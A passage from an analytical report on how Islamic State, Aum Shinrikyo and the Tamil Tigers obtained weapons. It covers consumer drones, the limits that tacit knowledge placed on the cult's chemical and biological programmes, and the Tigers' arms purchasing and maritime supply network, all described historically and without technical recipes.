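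When Iraqi forces began to retake Mosul, the group's largest city, in late 2016, investigators went in with them and found six weapons factories, according to Popular Science's *Report from ISIS factory of war reveals a vast, standardized arsenal*. The factories followed precise specifications from a central authority and reported their output to it, and inspectors signed off the finished weapons. Conflict Armament Research puts the output in the tens of thousands. James Beavan, an expert interviewed in von Hein's *'IS' weapons production unprecedented*, said the quality was far beyond anything previously seen from an insurgent force.

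These factories mostly made mortar bombs and rockets. The evidence that Islamic State standardised its drones in the same way is thinner, and Rassler partly infers it from how the group treated its other weapons. The most direct evidence comes from 21 internal documents on the drone programme, recovered in Mosul and introduced in the Combating Terrorism Center's *CTC Perspectives Examines New Documents on Islamic State Drone Program*. They include a four-page form with checklists for before and after each flight, boxes for the type of mission and space for comments. Two copies had been filled in, each in a different Iraqi province, which is too few to show how many pilots used the form. But both date from 2015 and already have a box for bombing, so the group was planning for armed drones at least ten months before one killed anybody.

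### What the group invented and what it assembled

Islamic State took a shop-bought quadcopter and added only small munitions and a simple way to carry them, which Rassler and two colleagues thought a capable high-school student could put together.

Islamic State's originality lay more in how it used the drones. Pilots used the drones' cameras to guide suicide drivers through the streets of Mosul by radio or phone and to help mortar crews correct their aim. But other groups had similar ideas. Hammes notes that between 2015 and 2017 separatists in Ukraine used small drones to attack four ammunition depots and destroyed hundreds of thousands of tons of ammunition, which is more physical damage than anyone has attributed to Islamic State's drones.

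Islamic State tried to develop its own aircraft. It built fixed-wing drones, some of wood, and used them mainly for longer scouting flights. It also bought engine plans for a large, fast drone and hired contractors to work on an automated anti-aircraft system. The drones Rassler describes in combat were much simpler. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues find that the group gradually stopped making whole drones and adapted finished ones instead. Sujan's network likewise bought mostly components in 2014 and complete systems from 2015.

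Islamic State had factories, foreign recruits with technical training, and whole cities to work in, but it still concluded that a shop-bought quadcopter was better than what it could build. This is probably the best evidence in the case that what the group could buy mattered more than its own research.

Islamic State did not need territory to make purchases, but it did for much of the rest of its drone programme. Mosul and Raqqa gave the group factories and machine tools to take over, explosives from captured military sites, and room to train pilots. Rassler calls control of cities and military facilities a critical factor in the programme's growth. The group had safe territory for about three years, while a submarine yard in a mangrove swamp lasts a few months at best. But a city factory is much harder to move or replace than a boatyard, so the programme was badly exposed once the front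 line reached it.

### How much damage the drones did

In October 2016, Kurdish soldiers were examining a drone they had brought down when it exploded, killing two of them and injuring two French soldiers. In January 2017, Islamic State released a video of quadcopters dropping munitions on vehicles and people. According to Rassler, by that spring the group was carrying out 60 to more than 100 drone bombings a month across Iraq and Syria, and it seems to have kept up that pace until at least June.

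Other counts are higher. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues write of dozens of small bombings a day during the battle for Mosul. In June a soldier near Raqqa told French journalists that drones attacked his position alone 15 or 16 times a day. If that rate was typical, his position would have seen more than 400 attacks a month. The soldier may have been counting every munition, or describing an unusually bad week. The monthly totals may also miss many attacks that nobody filmed or reported.

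General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, said that 70 drones flew in one 24-hour period in early 2017, with 12 overhead at one point, and that the Iraqi advance "nearly came to a screeching halt". Soldiers could do little except shoot at the drones with rifles. American jets controlled the sky above but could do almost nothing about a quadcopter hovering over a street.

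The drones killed few people. Military officials believed the bombings had caused more than a dozen deaths in total. At Rassler's rate, there would have been between 240 and 400 attacks in four months, or very roughly one death for every 20 or 30 attacks. Injuries were far more common. Rassler writes of dozens, while a surgeon in Mosul estimated in February 2017 that his hospital alone was receiving at least ten drone casualties a day, or about 300 a month. Even the higher figure is small compared with the battle's overall toll. The drones mattered more for slowing advancing troops, guiding other weapons and frightening people who could not tell when one was overhead.

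The drones were also cheap. Documents from Mosul show the group spending thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment, while the Pentagon launched a $700 million programme to counter small drones. That programme was also meant to protect American forces from other opponents, so not all of its cost can be attributed to Islamic State, but the gap in spending was still enormous.

### What ended the campaign

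By September 2017, reported sightings of Islamic State drones had fallen to seven for the month. Several things had changed during the year, and the order in which they happened helps to separate their effects.

The manufacturer, DJI, acted first. By April it had programmed its drones not to fly over large parts of Iraq and Syria, and in May it announced that owners would have to activate their drones online or lose most of the range and the live video. Jennifer Spindel, another reviewer in the roundtable, points out that a company that stays connected to its products can still influence how people use them. Nobel had no such influence over dynamite once it left the factory. But within months of DJI's flight ban, hackers were selling a way around it for $200, and others then released one for free. The attacks also continued at much the same rate until at least June, so the ban cannot have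 been decisive by itself.

The effectiveness of jamming is harder to judge. The coalition tried to turn all of Mosul into a no-fly zone for commercial drones. Islamic State's pilots reportedly found ways round this too, though Rassler is not sure these worked. Portable jammers helped troops who had them, but only when the jammer's operator noticed the drone in time.

The sharpest fall came after the group lost Mosul in July, and as it was losing Raqqa. That summer American aircraft also destroyed drone depots, workshops and pilot schools, and killed eight commanders said to be responsible for obtaining, arming and distributing the drones. Airstrikes and ground offensives hit the same places at the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The group no longer had anywhere safe to prepare drones and train pilots, and it had fewer fronts where its drones could be seen. The arrests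 in Spain and Denmark came in late September, too late to explain the decline.

Drones were still easy to buy, with shops selling more of them than ever. This open market had let Islamic State start its programme cheaply and replace a buyer it had lost, but it did not protect the group's workshops.

### Cartels, rebels and the war in Ukraine

The Iraqi army was among the first to copy the technique, and by April 2017 it was dropping munitions on Islamic State from its own quadcopters. That October, Mexican police arrested four men in Guanajuato state with a rifle and an armed drone. In July 2018, two drones flew to the home of Baja California's public safety secretary. One was used for surveillance from above while the other delivered two disabled grenades and a threatening message. A month later, attackers whose identity remains unclear tried to kill Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro,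 with two drones in Caracas, but both exploded away from their target.

Islamic State's videos showed the world that armed drones worked, but any group that already owned drones and explosives could have thought of combining them. Mexican traffickers, for example, had been interested in drones for years. American drug enforcement officials detected an average of 150 drone smuggling flights a year across the border between 2012 and mid-2014, before Islamic State had armed any drones.

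A few later users went further than Islamic State. In January 2018 a swarm of home-made drones attacked Russia's Khmeimim airbase in Syria, probably following pre-programmed routes. Many observers suspected Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, a rival jihadist group. Russian forces stopped the attack and nobody died. Rassler had found no case of Islamic State using pre-programmed drones, so this was an advance in tactics. Yet the guidance relied on ordinary satellite-navigation parts, and very similar drones had been on sale in an online arms market that Syrian rebels used. Ansar Allah's longer-range drones are a different case because they depended on Iran.

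After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the two countries' armies became the main source of improvements. Both adopted small first-person-view drones, which came from hobby racing and which a pilot steers through video goggles. Factories were soon making them by the million, and each side changed its designs and radio equipment every few months to cope with the other's jamming. No non-state group could pay for development on that scale, but anyone could watch the results online.

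By 2025 armed groups were drawing on that experience. That July, news reports described a Ukrainian counter-intelligence inquiry into whether Latin American volunteers had joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn drone skills for cartels. In August a drone attack on a police helicopter in the Colombian department of Antioquia killed 13 officers, and the government blamed former FARC units that had rejected the peace deal. Officials had attributed about as many deaths to Islamic State's entire drone bombing campaign. A homeland security official told the Senate that sensors detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the US–Mexico border in the second half of 2024. Most were probably scouting or smuggling, and the figure counts detections, so it is not comparable with the 150 smuggling flights a year of a decade earlier.

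None of this shows that cartels or guerrillas have developed a better drone than those on sale or in use in Ukraine. They have become more dangerous mainly because the drones available to them improved and their pilots gained experience, some of it perhaps in a foreign war. By 2025 armed groups were mostly copying armies, a reversal from Mosul, where an army had copied an armed group's use of consumer drones.

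## Why money and scientists did not give Aum Shinrikyo the weapons it wanted

Islamic State did best with drones it could buy ready-made, but the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted weapons that nobody sells, so it had to make them. The cult was rich and recruited graduates in science and medicine. Yet its biological weapons harmed nobody, its nuclear plans produced no weapon, and its chemical weapons killed far fewer people than its leader intended. A common explanation is that the cult lacked tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by practice and working beside experts. That explains some of these failures, but the cult also had an erratic leader and often stopped work because it thought the police were coming.

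### Skill that written instructions leave out

Most people who can ride a bicycle could not explain how they do it, and a page of instructions would not help a beginner much. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that bomb designers also rely on this kind of tacit knowledge. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, quotes their definition of it as "knowledge that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". People can write explicit knowledge down, copy it and send it to strangers.

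Secret information is usually explicit, which is why spies can steal it. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of an American atomic bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave their work top priority, but they took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. MacKenzie and Spinardi tell this story in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article from the same year. They acknowledge that producing the plutonium in a country ruined by war took a massive effort, so missing skill does not explain the whole delay. Britain also took longer than the Americans had, even though several British scientists had worked on the original bomb, each presumably seeing only part of the job.

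Formal education does not supply all of this knowledge either. According to Carrigan, engineers in Iran's uranium enrichment programme had plenty of information and all the materials they needed, but many of their machines destroyed themselves. The cause was a small habit of the technicians who assembled the parts. The programme lost a number of machines and probably weeks of work before finding it.

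After that, the Iranians could tell the next technician what to do. Philip Egert describes this kind of tacit knowledge in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of a book by the bioweapons scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. People could put it into words, but they usually notice that it matters only after working side by side. Other skills rest on unconscious habits or are too complex to describe, and a newcomer learns them only through long collaboration.

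Governments can gain weapons expertise by sending scientists abroad to train. Carrigan finds that states which built nuclear weapons, or came close, almost always relied on their own scientists rather than foreign recruits, but that many of the first generation had trained in foreign laboratories. Five South African laboratory heads, for example, had trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory. A cult could send a member to a foreign university under a false pretext, but it could not openly arrange years of training for a whole team.

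*Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) applied the idea to biology. Living organisms change and react to how people handle them, so working with them takes more practical judgement than working with predictable materials. The skill is also spread across a team, and no single member has all of it. Secrecy makes the work harder because it separates people who need to learn from one another.

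The 2014 book that grew out of this work estimates that South Africa spent more than $30 million over twelve years and produced only poisons for assassinations. Iraq spent over $80 million in the last five years of its programme alone, and its bombs would have destroyed most of their own contents. The Soviet programme, which the book also describes as a disappointment, cost an estimated $35 billion. But it did produce hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria, as Lynn Eden points out in the roundtable, so a patient state with a great deal of money can evidently get past the barrier.

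Eden also asks whether the argument will still hold with newer tools such as gene editing. In a podcast summarised by George Mason University (2024), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that new tools, including AI, create problems that take new expertise to solve. However, AI has improved a great deal since January 2024.

One weakness of the theory is that after any programme fails, an analyst can say its staff lacked the right skill, and nobody can check. Aum Shinrikyo is a better test than most cases because it ran chemical and biological programmes at the same time, under the same leader, with different results.

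### A rich cult that the police mostly left alone

According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the group began as a yoga studio founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s by Chizuo Matsumoto, who later took the name Shoko Asahara. It had about 4,000 members by 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* adds that it had three times as many members in Russia and assets worth more than $1 billion. Asahara at first claimed that he and his followers could prevent a coming apocalypse. Later he taught that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. Bleek thinks the last change followed Japan's 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

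The cult spent millions more on weapons. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, the biological programme cost about $10 million over six years, which would be about 1% of the cult's assets. A lack of money did not hold the programme back.

The cult's scientists were qualified, although most were young. The man in charge of biological weapons had a first degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and went on to doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor. According to Laser Wars' *A Japanese Doomsday Cult's Secret Search for Laser Weapons*, Hideo Murai, who ran the cult's "Ministry of Science and Technology", had been a researcher at Kobe Steel and liked science fiction.

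Aum Shinrikyo also faced little pressure from the police before 1995. It controlled about two dozen properties in Japan, built its own weapons plants and bought good equipment on the open market. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes a judgment that the Japanese police's pursuit of the cult was "remarkably lax". These easy conditions make the cult's failures more informative, because it would probably have done worse under real pursuit.

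### What each programme produced

Much of the early writing about the biological programme was wrong. Leitenberg (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons*, called it "serial propagation of misinformation". Japanese investigators had concentrated on the chemical weapons, which had killed people, and had apparently never questioned the key members in detail about the biological ones.

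In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues filled much of the gap by interviewing and writing to former leaders, some of them on death row. A second edition (2012) added more analysis. The former leaders were recalling events from more than fifteen years earlier and may have wanted to play down their own part. Japan executed Asahara and twelve of his followers in 2018, so researchers can no longer interview most of the people who knew the programmes best.

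In 1990 the cult made an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin, an extremely strong poison that bacteria produce. It released large volumes near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities did not notice. One member fell into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms. In 1993 the cult tried anthrax and then returned to botulinum, with no more success. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a harmful form of either organism. Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

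The chemical programme did produce a working weapon. In 1993 the cult made sarin, a nerve agent that German scientists had developed in 1938. In June 1994 it released sarin in the city of Matsumoto to try to kill the judges hearing a commercial dispute. The judges survived, but eight people in a nearby apartment building died. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 6,000, according to Fox News' *Study*. Global Security Newswire counts 20 deaths in the two attacks, one fewer than the total of these figures.

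Japan Today's *How close did the Aum cult come to getting a nuclear bomb?* (2025) repeats an allegation that Asahara ordered 70 tonnes of sarin, in theory enough to kill everyone on Earth. Killing that many people would require distributing the sarin perfectly, which no army could do. Danzig and colleagues found that the cult never learned to deliver any of its weapons with precision.

The cult built a moderately large chemical plant, but an accident in the summer of 1994 put it out of service. That autumn the cult tried and failed to recruit Russian chemical-weapons engineers to restart production. The plant was still idle when members attacked the subway the following March. They had prepared that attack in a hurry because they expected a police raid.

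Some of the cult's other projects were closer to science fiction. It bought land in Australia in the hope of finding uranium for nuclear weapons. Members visited an archive in Serbia to study Nikola Tesla's writings on earthquake machines, and the leaders discussed plasma guns and space mirrors several miles wide. None of these projects produced a weapon. The most advanced machine the cult owned was probably a military helicopter, bought second-hand from the former Soviet Union.

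Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) studied Aum's nuclear and chemical efforts as engineering projects. They blame its failure to get the weapons it wanted on unchecked fantasy, constraints imposed by its ideology, and capricious leaders. *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor* (Daly, Parachini and Rosenau, 2005) concludes more generally that large resources do not guarantee that a non-state group will acquire nuclear weapons, even if a state shelters it.

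### Why chemistry worked better than biology

Asahara was in charge of both programmes, both had money, and both risked discovery by the same police. These shared conditions cannot by themselves explain why only one of them killed people.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the interview project, attributes the difference to the kind of skill each science needs. Global Security Newswire quotes him as saying that biology takes "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", while a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe. His explanation fits the theory well, because chemists had put more of the necessary knowledge into writing, and a good education prepared someone to use it. The cult could also buy what it needed for chemistry on the open market.

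The cult's staffing complicates the comparison between its biological and chemical programmes. Its leading biologist had trained in virology, but both of its main biological weapons depended on bacteria, and Bleek notes that the biologist lacked tacit knowledge about working with them. If the cult had recruited an experienced bacteriologist and only mediocre chemists, the results might have looked different. With only one group to study, we cannot separate the difficulty of the subject from the quality of the people who happened to join. But the Soviet and American state programmes employed experts and still had poor results, which suggests that the subject matters too.

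Some of the cult's mistakes had little to do with manual skill. It tested its botulinum liquid on mice, which showed no ill effects, and then released the liquid anyway. In 1993 it began producing its anthrax material in bulk without any evidence that the material was dangerous. The scientists had the information they needed to reconsider, so the explanation for these decisions must lie elsewhere in the organisation.

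Danzig and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that makers of conventional bombs need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. The order seems right, but Aum Shinrikyo was much slower. It was already building chemical facilities in the autumn of 1990 but did not have sarin until 1993. The rule may cover only the time a capable team needs for the work itself, and leave out the accidents, interruptions and changes of plan that can account for most of the time a real clandestine group takes.

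### More causes than the failure needed

Asahara's whims are one possible cause of the biological failure. Bleek finds that they, rather than any outside event, probably led the cult to resume biological work in 1992. Senior members exaggerated their projects' progress to win his favour. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book adds that harsh punishment for failure encouraged people to report false results. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argues that a paranoid and fantasy-prone group is badly suited to sound scientific judgement. This is probably the best explanation for the mice, since a scientist who expects punishment for bad news has a strong reason to ignore it.

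Fear of the police also badly disrupted the cult's weapons work, although the police were doing little. In the autumn of 1990 they arrested three of the cult's leaders for buying land fraudulently, unaware that the cult was building chemical weapons facilities on it. The cult assumed that a raid was coming and dismantled both its chemical and its biological facilities. It did not seriously resume work on biological weapons until 1992. Danzig calls paranoia "an important disruptive factor" in such programmes.

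An interruption like this makes a team lose skill as well as time. Egert, citing Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, reports that the cult lost tacit knowledge when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons. Changing organisms has a similar effect, because much of what a team has learned about one does not carry over to the next. Fear and whim therefore help explain the cult's lack of practical skill, because they led its leaders to keep interrupting the people who might have acquired it.

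The cult made matters worse by rushing into bulk production before it had anything that worked on a small scale. Traffickers, by contrast, improved their low-profile vessels one small change at a time, and could draw on coastal boatbuilders who already had most of the tacit knowledge the work required.

Bleek concludes that the biological failure was "over determined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The cult seems not to have obtained a dangerous organism, and it would probably have struggled to grow one. Even if it had done both, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves to the organism, and their crude methods would have harmed few people outside the cult.

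Removing a single obstacle might not have rescued Aum's programme. Suppose an attack requires a group to get through four independent stages, with a 30% chance of success at each. Its overall chance is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8%. If someone solves one stage for it completely, the chance rises only to 2.7%. These percentages are invented for illustration.

The calculation is too reassuring in one respect, because the stages are not independent. One experienced specialist, or a leader willing to hear bad news, could have improved the odds at several stages at once. If all four chances rose from 30% to 60%, the overall chance would go from under 1% to about 13%. Bleek also warns that the cult struggled as much because of its own bungling as because the task was difficult, and that a later group might be less inept.

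The case also offers limited evidence about tacit knowledge, because the programme had several problems that might each have made it fail. The group certainly lacked skill, and that alone might have been enough, but we can't test whether the programme would have succeeded with a better biologist.

### Judging a group by its failures

By the end of 1993, Aum Shinrikyo had released tonnes of supposedly deadly material around Tokyo without making anybody ill. Someone who knew about all of its attacks up to then might well have dismissed the cult as a threat, but within fifteen months it had killed about 20 people and injured thousands.

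Danzig compares attempts to make such weapons to Russian roulette. Most fail, and the groups can look "almost laughable" when they do, but then "one of the chambers turns out to be loaded". Danzig and colleagues attribute much of the cult's eventual success to persistence. It had the time to keep making mistakes and trying again.

Repeated failure is weaker evidence than it feels. Let q be the chance that any one attack kills somebody, and suppose that an observer has seen ten attacks fail. The chance of ten failures in a row is

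(1 − q)¹⁰

which is still 5% when q is about 26%. By the usual statistical standard, then, ten harmless attacks cannot rule out that one attack in four would kill.

Aum Shinrikyo succeeded with chemical weapons, which suited its scientists better than biological ones, and not by repeating biological attacks until one happened to work. The roulette comparison is therefore misleading if it suggests that every attempt has the same odds. The cult's failures in biology were good evidence about its ability in biology but poor evidence about its ability in chemistry. People assessing a group should therefore consider what else it is working on and whether its next project needs the same skills as the last.

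The cult persisted and eventually made a weapon that German chemists had invented more than half a century earlier. It did serious harm with that weapon but came no closer to the nuclear and exotic weapons its leaders also wanted. A long run of failures is therefore better evidence that a group is unlikely to reach the frontier of technology than that it is unlikely to kill people, since killing may take only one success with an old weapon.

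Outsiders may also be unaware of a group's failures. Bleek argues that failed attacks can be early signs of more successful ones, but they serve as a warning only if someone recognises them as attacks. In 1993, during the cult's anthrax attempts, residents near one of its buildings in Tokyo complained of a foul smell. Police visited and took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

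## What the Tamil Tigers could buy on the world market

The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, or Tamil Tigers, mostly wanted ordinary military goods that plenty of people were willing to sell, unlike Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make weapons that nobody would sell it. The Tigers fought from 1983 to 2009 for an independent state for the Tamil minority in the north and east of Sri Lanka. They had an army, a navy and eventually a few aircraft, but very little industry.

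A group with money and agents abroad can buy what it cannot make, much as small countries do, and the Tamil Tigers did this. A buyer can choose the goods and try another dealer if the first refuses, whereas a sponsoring government decides what to give and when to stop. But the buyer has to find the money, hide the sale and get the goods home. India helped the Tigers in the 1980s, but they lost that support in 1987. Chalk (1999), in *Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam's (LTTE) International Organization and Operations*, an analysis for Canada's intelligence service, describes how they then extended their buying well beyond Afghanistan and Pakistan.

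### Raising the money

Between 600,000 and 800,000 Sri Lankan Tamils lived abroad, and most of the Tigers' money came from them. Some donors believed in the cause, including a doctor in the United States who may have given $4 million over a decade. Others gave under pressure, sometimes after violence. The Tigers also ran businesses, diverted money donated to charities and, according to a Swiss prosecutor cited by the South Asia Terrorism Portal, used false documents to obtain loans. A specialist quoted by Lanka Business Online said the leadership set a fundraising target for each country. Trusted managers abroad held the money meant for weapons and spread it across many investments.

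Nobody knows how much this raised. Reuters' *SLanka Tigers run multi-million dollar empire* (2007) cites the best-known estimate, $200 million to $300 million a year, from the defence magazine Jane's Intelligence Review. Open's *Tiger Terrain* puts the amount from the diaspora in 1999 at only about $2 million a month.

The editor of Jane's told ABC Radio Australia (2007) that almost all the money came from Tamils overseas. If so, the higher estimate is hard to believe, because each of them, including children, would have had to give $250 to $500 a year, or $1,000 to $2,000 for a family of four. In the late 1990s the Tigers were asking families for up to $1,000, and many must have given less or nothing. The total was probably well below $200 million, unless businesses and crime brought in more than the editor thought.

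### The buying department

Kumaran Pathmanathan, or KP, ran the Tigers' purchasing for many years. Chalk writes that most members of the "KP Department", including KP, had no military training. They learned to forge documents, arrange freight and invest money. They worked through front companies, as Islamic State later did, and coordinated much of the business from Singapore and Hong Kong.

In 1994, for example, the Tigers bought 60 tons of explosives from a Ukrainian plant. Arms sellers usually ask for an end-user certificate, in which a government confirms that the goods are for its own forces. A front company in Dhaka produced a forged one that named the Bangladeshi military. One of the Tigers' own freighters carried the cargo to Sri Lanka, where armed speedboats protected the unloading. In January 1996, the Tigers used a small part of the explosives to bomb the Central Bank in Colombo.

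In 1997 the Tigers got hold of a shipment of mortar bombs meant for the Sri Lankan army, which had agreed to buy 32,400 of them from a Zimbabwean state company for $3 million, or about $93 each. The Tigers apparently bribed a subcontractor to let one of their ships collect the order. They then faxed the American embassy claiming to have hijacked the ship, but investigators found that they owned it. A month later the Tigers were firing the bombs at the army.

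The editor of Jane's said that most of the Tigers' weapons came from raids on Sri Lankan bases rather than from purchases. By Chalk's account, one raid in 1996 yielded about $70 million worth of arms. In Rediff's *Ukraine, China supplied arms to LTTE*, a former Tiger commander says that most of the group's arms were Russian- or Chinese-made. The editor and the commander could both be right, because Sri Lanka's forces also used Chinese equipment.

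Purchases mattered most for things the Tigers could not count on capturing, such as bulk explosives, boat engines, electronics and anti-aircraft missiles. They bought Soviet-made shoulder-fired missiles from corrupt officials and insurgents in Cambodia. In April 1995 they shot down a military transport plane with a missile of this type, killing all 52 people on board.

### A merchant fleet and delivery at sea

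The Tigers needed thousands of artillery shells, and because Sri Lanka is an island, they needed ships to bring them in. Observer Research Foundation's *The Dynamics of LTTE's Commercial Maritime Infrastructure* says they bought their first large ship, a second-hand cargo vessel, from a Mumbai shipping magnate in 1984. They registered later ships to dummy companies in Bangladesh, Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore and Hong Kong. The fleet grew mainly because the Tigers lost their bases in India after assassinating Rajiv Gandhi, the former Indian prime minister, in 1991.

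By 1999 the Tigers had at least ten freighters. Chalk estimates that these supplied the war using only 5% of their time. They spent the other 95% carrying lawful cargo such as timber, rice and cement, which earned money and gave them an ordinary reason to visit ports.

*Sri Lanka learns to counter Sea Tigers' swarm tactics* (Fish, 2009) describes how the Tigers' fleet delivered supplies in its last years. Eight ships waited 1,500 to 2,000 kilometres from Sri Lanka as floating warehouses, showing no name or flag. When the Tigers needed supplies, a ship came to within 300 or 400 kilometres of the coast and transferred its cargo to fishing trawlers, which armed boats and suicide boats then escorted to shore. Much of this account comes from the commander of the Sri Lankan navy, who had good reason to present the fleet as formidable, but other descriptions broadly agree.

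### What the Sea Tigers did with bought parts

The escorts belonged to the Sea Tigers, a naval wing that had more than 3,000 members at its peak, according to *A Guerilla War At Sea* (Povlock, 2011). Unemployed engineering graduates designed its fibreglass boats, and workers in jungle workshops built them. Like the drug traffickers, the Sea Tigers made the hulls themselves and bought the parts that were difficult to make. The larger boats had four 250-horsepower outboard motors, and the fastest types reached about 45 knots. Povlock rates the boats' electronics as better than the navy's.

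The Sea Tigers had no proper harbours, so they hauled their boats inland on trailers and hid them. At sea they attacked in groups that mixed ordinary gunboats with suicide boats that looked the same, often among fishing vessels. Navy crews had only moments to tell them apart.

During the 1990s the Tigers destroyed perhaps a third to a half of the Sri Lankan navy's fighting vessels, including its largest warship. Fish lists 12 fast attack craft that they sank, including six Israeli-designed Dvoras, a type the navy had adopted specifically to fight the Tigers. These attacks kept the Tigers' supply route open and threatened the one to the army's garrison in Jaffna, the main Tamil city.

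The navy eventually copied them on a larger scale. It built hundreds of small fibreglass boats, each in about 45 days, and could send up to 60 into one battle. Clashes at sea fell from 21 in 2006 to 11 in 2007 and four in 2008. The new boats were not the only reason for this decline, because the army was capturing the Sea Tigers' bases over the same period.

### An air force of light aircraft

The Tigers' air wing consisted of a few Zlin-143s, single-engine Czech trainers with a top speed of 267 kilometres an hour. The military thought there were three, while Airforce Technology puts the number between two and five. SSPC's *Are LTTE Sea Tigers Getting Impatient?* shows that the air force already knew of two light aircraft and an airstrip in January 2006, more than a year before the first raid.

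The table covers the better-documented raids. It draws mainly on Defense Technology News' *Facts about air wing of Tamil Tigers* (2009) and a list kept by the South Asia Terrorism Portal, and leaves out the Tigers' own dead.

| Date | Target | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2007 | Katunayake air base, near Colombo | 3 killed, about 16 injured |
| April 2007 | Palaly base, Jaffna peninsula | 6 soldiers killed in a joint attack with artillery |
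| April 2007 | Oil storage, Colombo | Minor damage |
| October 2007 | Anuradhapura air base | 9 killed and 8 aircraft lost in a joint attack with ground commandos |
| April 2008 | Army front line at Welioya | No damage |
| August 2008 | Trincomalee naval base | 10 sailors wounded |
| February 2009 | Colombo | 2 killed, more than 50 injured; both aircraft lost |

The aircraft killed five people in the listed raids that they carried out alone. The government admitted slight damage to two helicopters at Katunayake, while Tamil Guardian's *Air Tigers bomb Katunayake* quotes airmen who said that up to 40% of the air force's strike capability was out of action. The 40% figure seems unlikely, because the Tigers dropped three bombs, one of which failed to explode, and the air force kept bombing them for two more years.

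Anuradhapura was the most damaging raid involving the Tigers' aircraft, but 21 commandos on the ground did most of the damage. FlightGlobal quotes an analyst who called it a serious blow to surveillance and training, although the fighter jets escaped. An earlier raid, in July 2001, did more damage without any air support, when 14 attackers on the ground destroyed eight military jets and three airliners at Katunayake and the airport next door. The Tigers' ground attackers did much more physical damage than their aircraft, which Povlock calls "at most a nuisance".

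The psychological effect was greater. Slow propeller planes flew at night to the home base of Sri Lanka's supersonic jets, bombed it and flew back unharmed. The international airport closed for several hours. Analysts quoted in Dawn called the raid a psychological setback for the military and feared an even bigger blow to the economy, though they spoke on the day it happened. By late 2008 the defence analyst Iqbal Athas, quoted on ReliefWeb, had counted nine sorties from which the aircraft escaped. The military said it had shot down one of the planes that September but published no proof.

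On 20 February 2009, with the army closing in, the last two pilots took off for Colombo on a suicide mission. Air defences brought down both planes, and one hit a government building.

### How the supply line failed

The Tigers moved almost everything they bought in bulk on about ten ships, and for years they could replace the ones they lost. The ASEAN Regional Forum's *Maritime security* (2009), a Sri Lankan navy presentation, lists six supply ships lost between January 1993 and June 2003, about one every 21 months.

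A ceasefire signed in 2002 broke down in 2006, and the navy first hunted the trawlers, destroying 11 within the year. It then found the warehouse ships, with help from Indian intelligence and possibly from American satellites. It sank the first on 17 September 2006 and three more in early 2007. In September 2007 a group of patrol ships, supported by old tankers and fishing trawlers, sailed 3,000 kilometres to the waters near Australia's Cocos Islands and sank three. A fourth escaped, but the navy caught it on 7 October. The Tigers had lost eight warehouse ships in less than 13 months, and no supply ship got through again.

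Foreign police were also pursuing the Tigers' buyers. Western governments had tolerated the group's offices for years, but the United States listed it as a terrorist organisation in 1997 and the European Union did so in May 2006. Kirinde (2006) reported in *Attack on arms ship exposes LTTE's desperation* that crackdowns in the United States and Canada were already hurting resupply. Arrests could disrupt purchases at once, but many convictions came too late to matter. An American court sentenced one senior Tiger only after the war ended.

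The Tigers had also sidelined KP in 2003 and did not bring him back until January 2009. Business Today's *KP* dates the group's disintegration from the decision to sideline him. In KP's own account, published in Peace for the World (2013), he spent 2008 sending warnings that the leader, Velupillai Prabhakaran, ignored, and returned to find the supply ships gone. KP has an obvious interest in this story, and nobody can say whether he would have kept the ships hidden.

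The navy's commander called the Tigers' loss of the ships one of the major turning points of the war. But the Tigers fought on for another 19 months, so the loss alone did not defeat them. They had stores on the island but could no longer replace the shells and mortar bombs they fired.

The Tigers had already suffered other setbacks in 2004. A regional commander defected, depriving them of thousands of fighters and much of the east, and in December the Indian Ocean tsunami wrecked many of the Sea Tigers' boats. In *The Sri Lankan Insurgency*, a doctoral thesis that uses interviews with both sides, Roberts (2016) objects that most histories rely on government sources, and argues that failures by Prabhakaran and the Tigers mattered as much as anything the government did.

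Povlock's account helps connect these explanations. In earlier campaigns, the Tigers returned to guerrilla fighting when they were losing. After 2006, Prabhakaran tried to hold all the territory they had gained. This meant fighting conventional battles, which used far more ammunition, just as the supply was failing. The army took the Tigers' last town in January 2009 and killed Prabhakaran that May. KP became leader in July and was under arrest by 5 August.

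### What money could not get them

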